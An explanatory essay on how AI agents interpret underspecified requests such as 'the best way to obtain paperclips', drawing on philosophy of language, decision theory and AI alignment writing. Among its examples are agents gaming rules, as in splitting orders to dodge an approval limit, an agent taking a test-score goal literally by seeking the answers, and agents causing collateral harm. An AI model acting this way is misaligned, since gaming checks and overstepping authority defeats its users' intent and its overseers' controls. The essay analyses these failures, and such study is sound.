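# Literal Readings of Underspecified Requests to AI Systems, and What "Best" Means

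## The paperclip request and what it leaves unsaid

People give AI systems instructions in ordinary language, which relies heavily on shared understanding. A request is underspecified when the available information does not settle which of several actions would satisfy the person who made it. Colleagues routinely handle such requests without trouble. AI safety researchers study them because an AI system may fill the gaps differently than a colleague would, and because some systems now spend money, send messages and change files in response to a single sentence.

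An office needs 1,000 paperclips by Friday, and on Monday someone there asks an AI system for the best way to obtain paperclips. The request leaves out the quantity, the deadline and the budget, so the words alone don't show whether forty dollars would be extravagant. It also doesn't specify whether the office may buy paperclips, borrow them from the firm upstairs, or take them from that firm without asking. Nor does it specify who should bear the burdens, which might include a courier's overtime, a supplier's loss on a mispriced listing, or an afternoon of the office manager's time. "Best" depends on a standard, meaning a rule or measure for ranking options, and the request doesn't supply one, though the cheapest shop may not be the quickest. It is also unclear whether the office wants a recommendation or wants the system to place the order.

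A coworker would fill in most of what the paperclip request leaves unsaid without noticing. For example, office managers rarely have to say "don't steal them." This is an unstated constraint, a limit on acceptable means that the request does not mention.

### Ambiguous, vague and underspecified

An expression is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. "Large paperclip boxes" on an order form could mean boxes of large paperclips or large boxes of ordinary ones. A vague expression has borderline cases instead. If the office asks for "a lot of paperclips", ten is too few and ten thousand is plenty, but no exact number marks where "a lot" begins. Kennedy's semantics handbook overview, *Ambiguity and Vagueness*, treats the two as distinct kinds of uncertainty about interpretation, although writers often discuss them together.

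The word "paperclips" on its own has neither problem, at least in an office. It has one relevant meaning, which covers steel and plastic clips, small and jumbo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with "is an uncle", which applies to a mother's brother and to a father's brother. The phrase isn't ambiguous just because it leaves the parent unspecified.

Whether a request is underspecified depends on its context as well as the meanings of its words. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls a query underspecified when the query and the available context together fail to determine the intended sequence of actions. If the system has two years of invoices, each for a box of 1,000 steel clips from the same supplier, the office's request leaves much less open.

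Not all researchers use "underspecification" this way. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with information removed, reserves the term for requests that nobody can fulfil without obtaining a missing fact, and uses "ambiguity" where several valid interpretations each lead to a complete answer. On those definitions the paperclip request looks more like ambiguity, since a system can return a usable plan without learning the budget. She and colleagues' definition fits the request better, because a system can complete it in many ways, only some of which would please the person who asked.

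*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that natural language should not fully replace formal languages, separates details the speaker is indifferent to from details the speaker expects the listener to infer. The office may not care whether the paperclips are silver or blue, but it does care whether they are stolen. The request mentions neither, so a system that treats every omission as permission will correctly assume that any colour is acceptable, but will also wrongly assume that theft is.

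*Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) sorts underspecified questions by what they lack. One of its categories is expressions missing a component that people would normally expect, and "best" with no measure attached fits it well enough. The question in the paper's title has a similar gap, since a football club might be rich in revenue or have a rich owner, and the two rankings may differ.

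### Models, agents and rewards

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one small piece at a time. Developers build it by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until the program predicts existing text well. They usually train it further to answer requests, using a score called the reward. The model produces an answer, and a person, another model or an automatic test scores it. The training procedure then adjusts the internal numbers to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. "Objective" is the wider term for whatever quantity a search or a training run works to increase.

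So both the office worker who writes the request and the developers who chose the reward can leave something out. The developers made that choice months before the request, very likely without considering paperclips.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools rather than only answering. She and colleagues describe the usual loop. The model receives the request and its context, chooses a tool, such as a web shop's order form, and fills in the details. The tool's output goes back to the model, which then calls another tool, asks the user something, or gives a final response. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, context and permission to act. A model whose harness includes the company credit card can do damage it couldn't do in a chat window.

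*AM-Bench* (2026) gives some idea of which gaps do the most harm once a system can act. It compares agents that have full instructions with agents whose instructions have a missing or ambiguous goal, piece of context or constraint. Without a clear goal, task completion fell by 57.2 percentage points, though some of those runs stopped because the agent had paused to ask for information. Without clear context, agents used on average 66,600 more tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) but succeeded no more often. Without clear constraints, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

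An office agent that doesn't know what to buy will visibly stall, but one that doesn't know the purchasing rules will deliver the paperclips, and the breach will be discovered later, if ever. How much blame the agent deserves depends on whether it could have guessed the rule. It could easily guess that theft is banned, but not which suppliers are on an approved list in somebody's drawer. A large fall in compliance could come from breaches of either kind of rule.

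### Three routes to a bad result

Suppose a crate of 40,000 paperclips arrives on Thursday with a large invoice. Three different kinds of mistake between the request and the delivery could have caused this.

The system may have misread a question about this week's shortage as an instruction to stock the cupboard for years. She and colleagues offer starker examples. In one, a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent sends Daniel $30, a plain error because the request was clear. In another, the user tells the agent only to "handle" something, and the agent pays the user's overdue tickets. The user could have meant that, but could also have wanted the agent to reject the charges or just report them. She and colleagues think the agent should have listed what was pending and asked.

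Alternatively, the system may have read the request correctly, as one for about 1,000 paperclips by Friday, but ranked the options by the wrong standard. It would then have chosen the crate for its low price per clip, without counting the storage space or the total bill. A standard that omits something important can work well enough on a few ordinary options but fail badly as the search widens. This is related to Goodhart's law, according to which a measure that tracks what people want tends to stop tracking it once they use it as a target.

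Another possibility is that the system understood everything, including that nobody wanted a crate, but pursued a different goal. If its developers had trained it with a reward that grew with the size of each sale, it might describe the office's wishes perfectly and still order the crate.

These failures all look the same at the loading dock, but they need different remedies. Asking the office how many paperclips it needs will clear up a misreading. It does less to fix a bad standard, because people often don't think to mention storage until the delivery arrives. It doesn't help with a system that has another aim, because the system already had that information. She and colleagues limit their work to misunderstandings and unjustified assumptions and treat malicious behaviour by agents as a separate concern, so their remedies should not be counted as remedies for a system that interprets the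 request correctly but does something else.

### Wiener's bottle factory

The worry is much older than language models. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner might go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener connected the factory with old stories in which magic grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as a consolation payment after machinery kills his son.

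Wiener argues that when two agents that are foreign to each other work towards a common purpose but communicate incompletely about it, the results will be unsatisfactory. If the machine also acts too fast for anyone to step in, he says, its owners had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Speed matters more to this argument than the quotation suggests. Wiener compared the owner of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he can't sense where his limbs are. The bottle manufacturer could have stopped the line at any time, but he didn't have the information he needed to know that he should. An incomplete purpose is therefore most dangerous when nobody can see the results in time to correct them. An office that checks a proposed order before sending it is in a far better position than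 one that discovers the mistake when the invoice arrives.

Wiener also gave a military example. If a machine learned to fight through war games whose rules for victory didn't match what the country wanted, it might win on points at the cost of national survival. In both examples, the machine has the wrong standard of success. Wiener came closer to the problem of a system with other aims when he used a comparison with slavery to argue that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

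He did not cite a real factory that had been ruined. His evidence that machines could surprise their makers came from draughts programs, which could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training. The machines he knew were also given their purposes as numerical weights and had no information about what a bottle is for. A language model trained on a great deal of writing about offices differs in this respect, so his warning about incomplete purposes does not automatically apply to it.

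### The paperclip maximizer is a different example

Many readers will associate paperclips and AI with the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment from the early 2000s. LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, defines an expected paperclip maximizer as an agent that always prefers the action it expects to lead to more paperclips. In the more detailed version, the agent values an outcome by adding up how long each paperclip lasts over the lifetime of the universe. If n paperclips last t₁, t₂, …, tₙ seconds, the total is U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ. Another paperclip always raises U, so no quantity is ever enough. The office, by contrast, needs only 1,000 paperclips by Friday.

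The best-known early text, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), uses the paperclip example twice, but nobody in it asks a machine for paperclips. The paper first argues that a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, need not share human motives. Its only goal could be something "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing a goal system, and the resulting machine converts first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

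Retellings have blurred this. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter about Bostrom, describes a system whose task is to improve a paperclip factory's output, which is close to Wiener's example of the bottles. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, stayed nearer to the original argument and reported that Bostrom devised the example to expose flaws in how people picture superintelligence.

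Whether Bostrom devised the paperclip example is disputed. The edit history of LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer* page shows that editors first credited Bostrom, then conversations between Bostrom and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and later a message by Yudkowsky on the Extropians mailing list. Yudkowsky wrote of an intelligence making endless paperclips in a message of 11 March 2003. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference that summer but had presumably written it some time before, so the dates don't settle the question. The paper cites two works by Yudkowsky on other matters and credits nobody for the paperclips.

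Yudkowsky and Bostrom also seem to have drawn different lessons from the image. According to the historical note in LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, many people took the example to be about an AI that somebody had told to make paperclips. That would be an outer alignment failure, in which humans give a system the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since said he meant an inner alignment failure, in which humans give a system one goal and its internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to humans. The note is good evidence of what Yudkowsky says he intended, but weaker evidence about Bostrom, whose story of the programmers' mistake reads more naturally as an outer alignment failure.

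Under either lesson, the catastrophe comes from the goal a system has after development, not from a user's loose wording. Bostrom discussed loose wording in the same paper, a few paragraphs after he first mentioned paperclips, and was fairly hopeful about it. He suggested that people could enlist a superintelligence to help determine "the real intention of our request", which would lower the risk that a badly phrased wish would lead to something they regretted. He added that this was no excuse for complacency about the machine's top-level goal.

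## What it means to take a request literally

Bostrom's hope that a machine could work out the real intention behind a request assumes that what people say can differ from what they intend. Philosophers of language disagree about how much. Some think a sentence has a literal meaning of its own, which a listener could act on even after missing the speaker's intention. Others think a sentence has no literal meaning until a listener supplies unstated assumptions.

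### The hamburger in plastic

The best-known case for the second view comes from the American philosopher John Searle. In *Literal meaning* (1978), he imagined ordering a hamburger in a restaurant, medium rare, with ketchup and mustard but not much relish. It arrives cooked as he asked, but inside a cubic yard of solid plastic that only a jackhammer could open. In another version, the hamburger is a mile wide, and the staff knock down the wall and slide the edge in. The order didn't mention plastic or width.

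Applied to requests in general, the argument runs like this:

1. To carry out a request, the listener has to choose one course of action.
2. The words alone don't exclude courses of action that the speaker would plainly reject.
3. What excludes them is a set of background assumptions, for instance that customers want to eat the food and can't chew through plastic.
4. Nobody can write all these assumptions into the request. There is no end to them, and any sentence that states one of them relies on further assumptions.
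5. So the words alone don't settle what to do.

The fourth premise needs a close look. If the office asks for paperclips "in ordinary packaging", a warehouse could take that to mean a pallet, so the extra words also depend on background assumptions. But a customer only has to exclude the misreadings the listener might act on. There are hardly any with a waiter, but when nobody knows the listener's assumptions, it's hard to say when the customer has excluded enough.

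Searle wanted a stronger conclusion than the fifth step. He was inclined to say that the restaurant hadn't obeyed him at all, rather than that it had obeyed him too literally. He was attacking the idea that every sentence has a literal meaning independent of any context. Even "the cat is on the mat" becomes puzzling if the cat and the mat are drifting through outer space, where without gravity neither is above the other.

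### Water in the refrigerator

Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores gave a shorter example in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), a book critical of AI research. One person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another says yes. The first looks, can't find it, and asks where it is. The second answers that it is in the cells of the eggplant.

The answer is true but useless to a thirsty person. Meaningness' *purpose of meaning*, a web essay on the exchange, moves it to a biochemistry laboratory, where someone wants to store a chemical that traces of moisture would ruin. That person needs to know about the water in the eggplant. The essay also describes a listener who correctly guesses that the questioner is thirsty and says yes because there is some weak lemonade. So knowing the general purpose helps, but it may not be enough.

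Winograd (1973), who had written language programs himself, observed in *Procedural Model of Language Understanding* that speakers depend on an intelligent hearer to fill in whatever is missing. He and Flores later doubted that AI's formal methods could do this. John McCarthy (1986), one of the founders of AI, disagreed in a short note, *Winograd's vagueness*. He said he especially liked the refrigerator question and admitted that some of the book's examples were a problem for existing formal methods. But he thought the answer was better formal methods, including a formal treatment of context and more elaborate "non-monotonic" reasoning, in which a system can withdraw a conclusion when it learns something new. He didn't try to work out the refrigerator example, so the note doesn't show that these methods could handle it.

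### The case for a minimal meaning

The main defenses of literal meaning against Searle are Emma Borg's *Minimal Semantics* (2004) and Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore's *Insensitive Semantics* (2005). All three philosophers accept that words such as "I", "today" and "that" depend on context. They argue that once a listener has worked out what those words refer to and resolved any ambiguity, the sentence has a minimal content that stays the same in every context.

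Cappelen and Lepore's best evidence is that people can accurately report what others said in very different situations. If an office worker says "the paperclips have arrived", a friend in another country who knows nothing about the office can truthfully report that the worker said the paperclips have arrived. This would be hard to explain if the meaning changed with each speaker's background assumptions. Borg adds that knowing what would make a sentence true is different from being able to tell whether it is true. On her view, someone could understand the sentence about the cat and still not know whether it is true of the cat in space.

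These philosophers mostly discuss statements, but the view extends naturally to orders. A minimalist can say that the restaurant did bring Searle a hamburger, and so complied with the minimal content of his order while giving him nothing he wanted. That seems a fair answer to Searle's stronger conclusion. It doesn't affect the numbered argument, because minimal content is meant to fit many different situations. Stealing one paperclip satisfies the minimal content of "obtain paperclips", and so does buying forty thousand on credit. Borg, Cappelen and Lepore don't claim that minimal content determines which of these the listener should do, and the listener has to decide that by other means.

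So for an office agent, the dispute mainly affects whether we say after a fiasco that the agent complied with the request terribly or that it didn't comply.

### How listeners get from words to meaning

The standard account of those other means comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice, who presented it in lectures in 1967 and published part of them as "Logic and Conversation" (1975). Grice distinguished what a speaker says from what the speaker implies by saying it. He argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, and when the literal meaning would be an odd thing to say, they look for a further meaning that would make sense. He sorted the expectations behind this reasoning into four groups of "maxims".

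Suppose the office manager says on Monday, "We're out of paperclips, and the board papers go out on Friday." A colleague replies, "There's a stationer on Mill Street." Taken literally, the manager has only said that the paperclips have run out and when the board papers will be sent, and the colleague has only said where a shop is.

Grice's maxim of relation is to be relevant. Mentioning the board papers is relevant if they need paperclips, which makes Friday a deadline. Mentioning the stationer is relevant only if the colleague thinks it sells paperclips and will be open in time. The maxims of quantity are to give as much information as the conversation needs and no more. The manager hasn't named a brand or a budget, so the colleague can assume that ordinary clips at an ordinary price will do. If the colleague knew that the shop charged triple, he should have said so.

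Quality means not saying what one believes to be false or lacks evidence for, so the colleague can assume that the cupboard is empty. Manner covers clarity and brevity. If the manager had asked the colleague to "cause paperclips to come into our possession", he would have wondered why she was avoiding the word "buy". The office's request to the AI system has a milder version of this problem, because "obtain" is more formal than "buy". A listener could take it as a hint that borrowing is welcome, or as the way people write at work.

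These inferences are guesses, and the speaker can cancel them. The manager could add "but I have plenty at home" without contradicting herself. Later researchers have turned this kind of reasoning into formal models of speakers and listeners.

The ban on stealing is harder to derive from the maxims. Grice's listener looks for a further meaning when a remark would otherwise be odd, such as the mention of board papers, but it isn't odd to leave theft unmentioned. Theft hadn't occurred to the manager, just as the plastic hadn't occurred to Searle, so she wasn't hinting at a ban. A system could therefore be very good at picking up hints and still miss the limits that nobody thinks to hint at.

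### Four things people call "literal"

People use the word "literal" for at least four kinds of behaviour, and the paperclip office could meet all of them in a week.

An AI system can take a request too literally in at least three ways. It can keep to the minimal meaning of the sentence, as when someone asks whether there are any paperclips in the building and the system says yes because one is holding an old lease together. It can miss an implied meaning, as when a manager mentions that the office has run out of paperclips and the system replies that it has noted the fact, though she was asking for help. It can also understand the request but ignore an unstated constraint, as when it knows it should buy 1,000 paperclips by Friday and pays for them by cancelling the order for someone's new chair.

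The last kind is knowingly using a loophole. The office requires a manager's approval for any order over $50. The system knows the rule is meant to control spending, but it places six orders of $49 to avoid needing approval.

An observer who sees only the six orders can't be sure that this was a loophole, because a system that didn't understand the rule's purpose might do the same. Seeing how the system acts when the literal reading is inconvenient helps distinguish the two cases. A system that is exploiting the rule will tend to read it literally only when that is to its advantage, whereas one that doesn't understand the rule will misapply it whether or not it benefits.

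### Children who know what was meant

BOLD describes how the psychologist Tomer Ullman told his five-year-old son, who was watching videos, to put the phone down. The boy put it down on the table and kept watching, although Ullman was sure the boy had understood what he meant.

In *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021) asked 260 parents about 425 children and found that children's use of loopholes was common and varied. It began at around five or six and tapered off from around nine or ten. Bridgers and her colleagues proposed that people use loopholes when their goals conflict with someone else's but they are under pressure to cooperate. In a further experiment, adults judged that a loophole would get a child into less trouble than plain disobedience. In the workshop paper *Loopholes*, Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues (2021)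 reported that children increasingly made the same distinction as they got older, from age four to ten.

*Learning Loopholes*, a later paper from the same group, reports four studies with 733 participants in the United States. The first again put the starting age for loopholes at five or six. In the second, children aged 4 to 10 thought that loopholes would get them into less trouble than not complying. In the third, children aged 5 to 10 expected other children to use more loopholes when the goals conflicted. The children also became better at inventing loopholes. Bridgers told Scientific American that a child may not want to cooperate but may find it risky to refuse outright.

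*Skirting the Sacred* (Parece, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023) compared neutral situations with ones that involved a moral violation, in an experiment with 360 participants. People again treated a loophole as less bad than defiance in the neutral situations, but as equally bad in the moral ones. An office might laugh about the six orders of $49, but it would probably judge an employee who took items and said "you never said to pay for them" as harshly as one who admitted stealing them.

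Parents' reports are weak evidence that loophole use tapers off with age, since older children may use loopholes that their parents don't notice. Much of the other evidence comes from people's judgements and predictions about a situation, which may differ from how they would act in it. But the most important finding here doesn't depend on the exact ages. A child who exploits an instruction has to know what the parent meant in order to stay just outside it, so very literal behaviour can reflect good understanding combined with a different goal. *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior* addresses the separate question of whether language models have the understanding that loopholes require.

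### Compilers and "Do What I Mean"

Some systems do have a fixed literal reading of what they are given. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run, and the programming language's definition specifies what each construct means. In the language C, a programmer who wants to check whether x equals 5 must write two equals signs. With only one, the program sets x to 5 and continues as if the check had succeeded. Many compilers warn about this but still translate what the programmer wrote. The mistake can be frustrating to find, but it has the same effect every time, and the programmer can look up the rule.

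Unlike C, English has no standard that defines what its statements mean, so "literal" means something weaker when the request is in English. Even the C standard is incomplete, since it doesn't specify the order in which a program must evaluate a function's inputs, and different compilers may use different orders.

In the late 1960s, Warren Teitelman tried the opposite approach in a version of the programming language Lisp. His facility, called DWIM for "Do What I Mean", was triggered when the system couldn't run something, such as an unknown name. It compared the name with known ones and corrected likely typing errors, sometimes after asking the user. It also handled cases where people missed the shift key and typed an 8 or a 9 instead of a bracket.

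The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, tells of a user at the research centre Xerox PARC who typed a command to delete his backup files, whose names all ended in a dollar sign. There weren't any, so a DWIM feature in the command interpreter displayed a message that it was assuming he meant to delete everything, and began doing so. He stopped it after it had deleted about half a dozen files. The source is humorous, but the anecdote fits the way DWIM worked. DWIM could find a valid command that looked like the one he typed, but it didn't take into account that people rarely want to erase a whole disk.

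DWIM also looked for the user's meaning only when the literal instruction failed, so it couldn't help someone whose instruction ran without error but did the wrong thing. An order for 40,000 paperclips is valid, and the shop's software would not have flagged it as an error.

### The Genie coefficient

AI agents accept any English sentence and can act on almost any reading of it. In their July 2026 essay *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, Schneier and Raghavan proposed measuring how far an agent's actions depart from what the user meant. The name "Genie coefficient" is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far a distribution of income is from perfect equality. The Genie coefficient is still a proposal, and the essay gives no formula for it.

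Schneier, a security specialist, and Raghavan, a computer scientist, describe two types of failure, both of which can occur in a single task. In the first, the agent does the wrong thing because it reads the request too literally. They name this after Dionysus, who granted Midas his golden touch. Their examples include an agent that buys a coffee plantation for someone who asked for coffee, and one that deals with spam calls by changing the user's phone number. In the second, named after the golem of Jewish legend, the agent does the right thing but causes collateral damage. An agent asked for a concert ticket might pose as millions of buyers in the online queue and crowd out everyone else.

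Ordinary errors, such as an agent fetching the second quarter's figures instead of the third's, don't count as taking a request literally. Schneier and Raghavan also leave out cases where an outsider has tricked the agent.

Testers would run agents in a sealed copy of a real system, with real tools that an agent could misuse. Each task would contain a trap, such as a tempting misreading or an unauthorised shortcut, and some tasks would have no honest solution. Testers could also give the same request in several contexts that call for different actions. They would run each model in several harnesses to find out which limits restrain it, and would score the two types of failure both separately and together. The scores would reflect an agent's worst behaviour and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. Testers would also measure whether the agent does the job, since an agent that refused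 everything or never stopped asking questions would otherwise look perfect.

The two types don't correspond exactly to the four kinds of literal behaviour. Cancelling the chair is a golem failure and most misreadings belong with Dionysus, but knowingly using a loophole has no type of its own, because Schneier and Raghavan assume that the agent is trying to comply, which is hard to tell from outside. Their paper *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* treats the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face as genie behaviour, saying that an OpenAI model took the goal of a high test score literally and went looking for the answers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents involved seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

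Schneier and Raghavan judge an AI's reading of a request by what a "reasonable person" would have taken it to mean, which they say takes human judgement to decide. They borrow this standard from the way we judge people, and would also use it to assign responsibility. Users would be responsible for the plain intent of their requests, and betraying that intent would count as misbehaviour by the AI. A reader of Schneier's blog objected that people who choose to use an unreliable tool are responsible for what it does.

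Reasonable people also read the same request differently. Schneier and Raghavan acknowledge that misunderstandings become more likely as two people differ more in age, culture and background. Nobody reasonable would pose as millions of buyers, but plenty of people open the ticket page on both a phone and a laptop, and some would ask three friends to queue as well. An assistant who spent $45 on paperclips without asking would be thanked in some offices and reminded of the purchasing policy in others. A benchmark that kept only the tasks on which nearly all its judges agree would produce more reliable scores, but it would leave out many of the requests on which a sensible colleague would hesitate.

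## What "best" needs before it picks anything out

A sensible colleague may hesitate over the paperclip request because of the word "best", even though every word in the request is familiar. Besides the missing standard, "best" needs an option set, meaning the alternatives being compared. The office hasn't given the AI system an option set either, since it hasn't said whether the alternatives include a factory order or the box next door.

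### "Good" depends on its noun

The British philosopher Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil* (1956) that "good" works differently from adjectives like "red". If one person sees that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, together they know it is a red car. They can't learn that it is a good car by combining separate observations that it is good and that it is a car. Geach called adjectives like "red" predicative and adjectives like "good" attributive. "Big" is also attributive, since a big flea is an animal but not a big animal.

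What makes a knife good differs from what makes a stomach good, but Geach denied that this makes "good" ambiguous. He compared it with "square of", which has one meaning even though squaring 2 doubles it and squaring 3 triples it. The answer is fixed once someone supplies the number. "Best" can likewise have a single meaning and still leave the office's request underspecified.

Geach said that "thing" and "event" are too empty to convey a standard of goodness unless the context supplies one, and "way", the noun in the request, is nearly as empty. The words "to obtain paperclips" supply part of a standard, because a way that produces no paperclips is a bad one. But several ways do produce them, and the phrase gives no standard for ranking them.

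Geach also pointed out that we can call a man a good burglar without commending him. A tennis stroke is a human act, but a good tennis stroke needn't be a good human act. Similarly, taking a box from the office next door could be an excellent way to get paperclips but a bad thing to do.

Geach claimed that "good" always depends on a noun in this way, so nothing is simply good. Many philosophers agree about cars and knives but reject the general claim. Interpreting the paperclip request requires only the narrower claim.

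### The A train

Sentences about how to reach a goal leave a similar gap. *Anankastic Conditionals and Related Matters* (von Fintel and Iatridou 2006) discusses "If you want to go to Harlem, you have to take the A train", an example from Kjell Johan Sæbø. The sentence means that every available way of getting to Harlem involves the A train, so it is false if a bus also goes there. A speaker who instead says "you ought to take the A train" allows that other routes reach Harlem and says that the A train is better.

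On von Fintel and Iatridou's account, "ought" brings in a second standard. The goal separates the routes that reach Harlem from those that don't, and the second standard ranks the ones that do. Speakers usually leave this standard unstated, and it might be speed, the fare or a dislike of buses. "The best way to obtain paperclips" works the same way, with paperclips as the goal and an unstated standard ranking the ways of getting them.

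Linguists disagree about how the goal becomes part of what these sentences mean. Von Fintel and Iatridou proposed that the sentence contains an unpronounced purpose clause, roughly "in order to go to Harlem". *A pragmatic solution to anankastic conditionals* (2025) argues that the puzzle is more general and explains it by how people reason in conversation. Neither explanation determines which route is best for a traveller.

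A listener may not accept the goal behind a request. In the philosopher R. M. Hare's example, someone who says "If you want sugar in your soup, you should ask the waiter" accepts the wish as a goal, while someone who says "If you want sugar in your soup, you should see a doctor" treats it as a symptom. If an office wanted 100,000 paperclips, it might be right to treat that wish as a symptom too.

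### Five ways to get paperclips

Suppose the office has five options, and an hour of staff time costs it $20.

| Option | Price | Staff time | Ready | Clips | Total cost | Cost per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Go to the shop | $12 | 1 hour | Today | 1,000 | $32 | 3.2 cents |
| B. Order online | $7 | 0.1 hour | 3 days | 1,000 | $9 | 0.9 cents |
| C. Order from the factory | $300 | 0.1 hour | 14 days | 100,000 | $302 | 0.302 cents |
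| D. Take a box from next door without asking | $0 | 0.1 hour | Today | 1,000 | $2 | 0.2 cents |
| E. Bend wire by hand | $20 | 10 hours | 2 days | 1,000 | $220 | 22 cents |

If theft is excluded, B is cheapest, A is soonest and C is cheapest per clip. A system could recommend any of the three and truthfully call it the best by some ordinary standard. If the options include D, it is best by all three standards. It costs $2, takes six minutes compared with an hour for the shop, and works out to a fifth of a cent per clip.

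The office can reject E without choosing among those standards. Compared with E, A costs less money, uses less staff time and yields the same number of clips sooner. One option dominates another when it is at least as good in every relevant respect and better in at least one, so A dominates E. B doesn't dominate E, because B's parcel arrives on Thursday and E's bent wire would be ready on Wednesday. Dominance still depends on which respects are relevant. If the office wanted a team-building exercise, ten hours of bending wire might count in E's favour.

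The Friday deadline rules out C, which would arrive ten days late. A costs $23 more than B and arrives three days sooner, so if each day of waiting cost the office the same amount, A would be better whenever that amount was more than about $7.67. But an office that needs the clips on Friday loses nothing by waiting until Thursday for B, which favours B unless it might arrive late. If B has a one-in-twenty chance of missing the deadline, A has the lower expected cost only if missing it would cost the office more than $460.

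The system could treat the ban on theft as a penalty or as a limit on the options. Suppose it adds a $10 penalty to D. D then costs $12, which is more than B at $9. But if the online shop raises its price by $5, B costs $14 and theft is the best option again. A manager who says "don't steal them" wants D off the list, whatever the online shop charges.

### Optimal and maximal options

Amartya Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) distinguishes two things that "best" could mean. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other option in the set, and maximal if no other option is better. The optimal and maximal options are the same when the set is finite and the standard ranks every pair of options consistently, but they may differ when the standard can't rank some pairs.

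For example, the office might care about total cost and delivery time but not know how much money a day's earlier delivery is worth. It would then call one option better than another only if that option was ahead on one measure and not behind on the other. With C and D gone, A is better than E. But B is cheaper than A and A arrives sooner than B, so neither is at least as good as the other. The office therefore has no optimal option and two maximal ones, A and B.

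Sen argued that people often have to choose before they finish judging the alternatives. He discussed Buridan's ass, which starves because it can't decide between two haystacks. If the ass can't rank the haystacks, neither is optimal, but both are maximal and either is much better than starving. An office that had no paperclips on Friday because it couldn't rank A and B would have made the same mistake.

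He also argued that it can matter who does the choosing. A guest at a garden party may be delighted if the host gives her the most comfortable chair, but may think it rude to take that chair herself. Similarly, the office could accept a box of paperclips from its neighbours, but it shouldn't take one without asking. Either way, it would have the same paperclips on the same day at about the same cost, so the table wouldn't show the difference.

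Ties cause less trouble. If a second online shop sold the same clips on the same terms, both orders would be optimal, and the system could pick either.

Some option sets have no best member. Suppose the factory sells any quantity at 0.3 cents a clip, and placing an order takes $2 of staff time. An order of n clips then costs 0.3 + 200/n cents per clip, which is 0.302 cents for 100,000 clips and 0.3002 cents for a million. A larger order always costs less per clip, so there is no cheapest one. The office would have to set a limit or accept an order that is good enough.

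A ranking can also be circular. Suppose one manager ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three managers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Every option loses a majority vote to another, so none is even maximal.

### Options that are on a par

*The possibility of parity* (2002), by the philosopher Ruth Chang, argues that when someone can't rank two options, the options needn't be equally good. Suppose someone is choosing between careers in accounting and skydiving and judges that neither is better. If the careers were equally good, slightly higher pay for the accountant should make accounting the better choice. Often it doesn't, which suggests that the careers weren't equally good. Chang called this the small-improvement argument.

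Gray's lecture slides, *Optimization and Maximization*, give a similar case in Sen's terms. Someone compares saving a life, winning a sum of money and winning a larger sum. The larger prize is better than the smaller one, but neither prize is better than, worse than or equal to saving the life. None of the three is optimal, but saving the life and winning the larger prize are both maximal.

Chang argued that such options can still be comparable. She supposed that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they aren't equally creative. She then imagined a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone with almost no talent. Mozart is clearly more creative than the last sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang held that such a small difference between neighbours in the series can't make Mozart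 comparable to one and incomparable to the other. Working back up the series, she concluded that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. If so, they stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she called being "on a par".

This second argument resembles the puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to destroy the heap but removing them all does. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objected that the argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable", as the puzzle relies on the vagueness of "heap". Chang had foreseen the objection and argued that "comparable" isn't vague, but Elson thinks her defence fails. If Elson is right, the case for a fourth relation is weaker, but that wouldn't show that the careers were equally good, since the small-improvement argument doesn't use the series of sculptors. Chang also had to answer critics who thought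 that the vagueness of "better than" explained the comparison between the careers.

A manager who can't choose between A and B has probably just not thought about it for long. A useful check, based on the small-improvement argument, is to take a dollar off B. If she then chooses B at once, she probably regarded the two as roughly equal. If she still hesitates, a system that breaks every tie by price would wrongly treat her hesitation as indifference. Parity is more plausible when the options differ in kind, as when the office compares the cheapest clips with clips from a local workshop it would like to support.

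### Whose standard counts

A system also has to decide where the standard should come from. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished six things developers could align an AI system with, which lead to different decisions about the paperclips.

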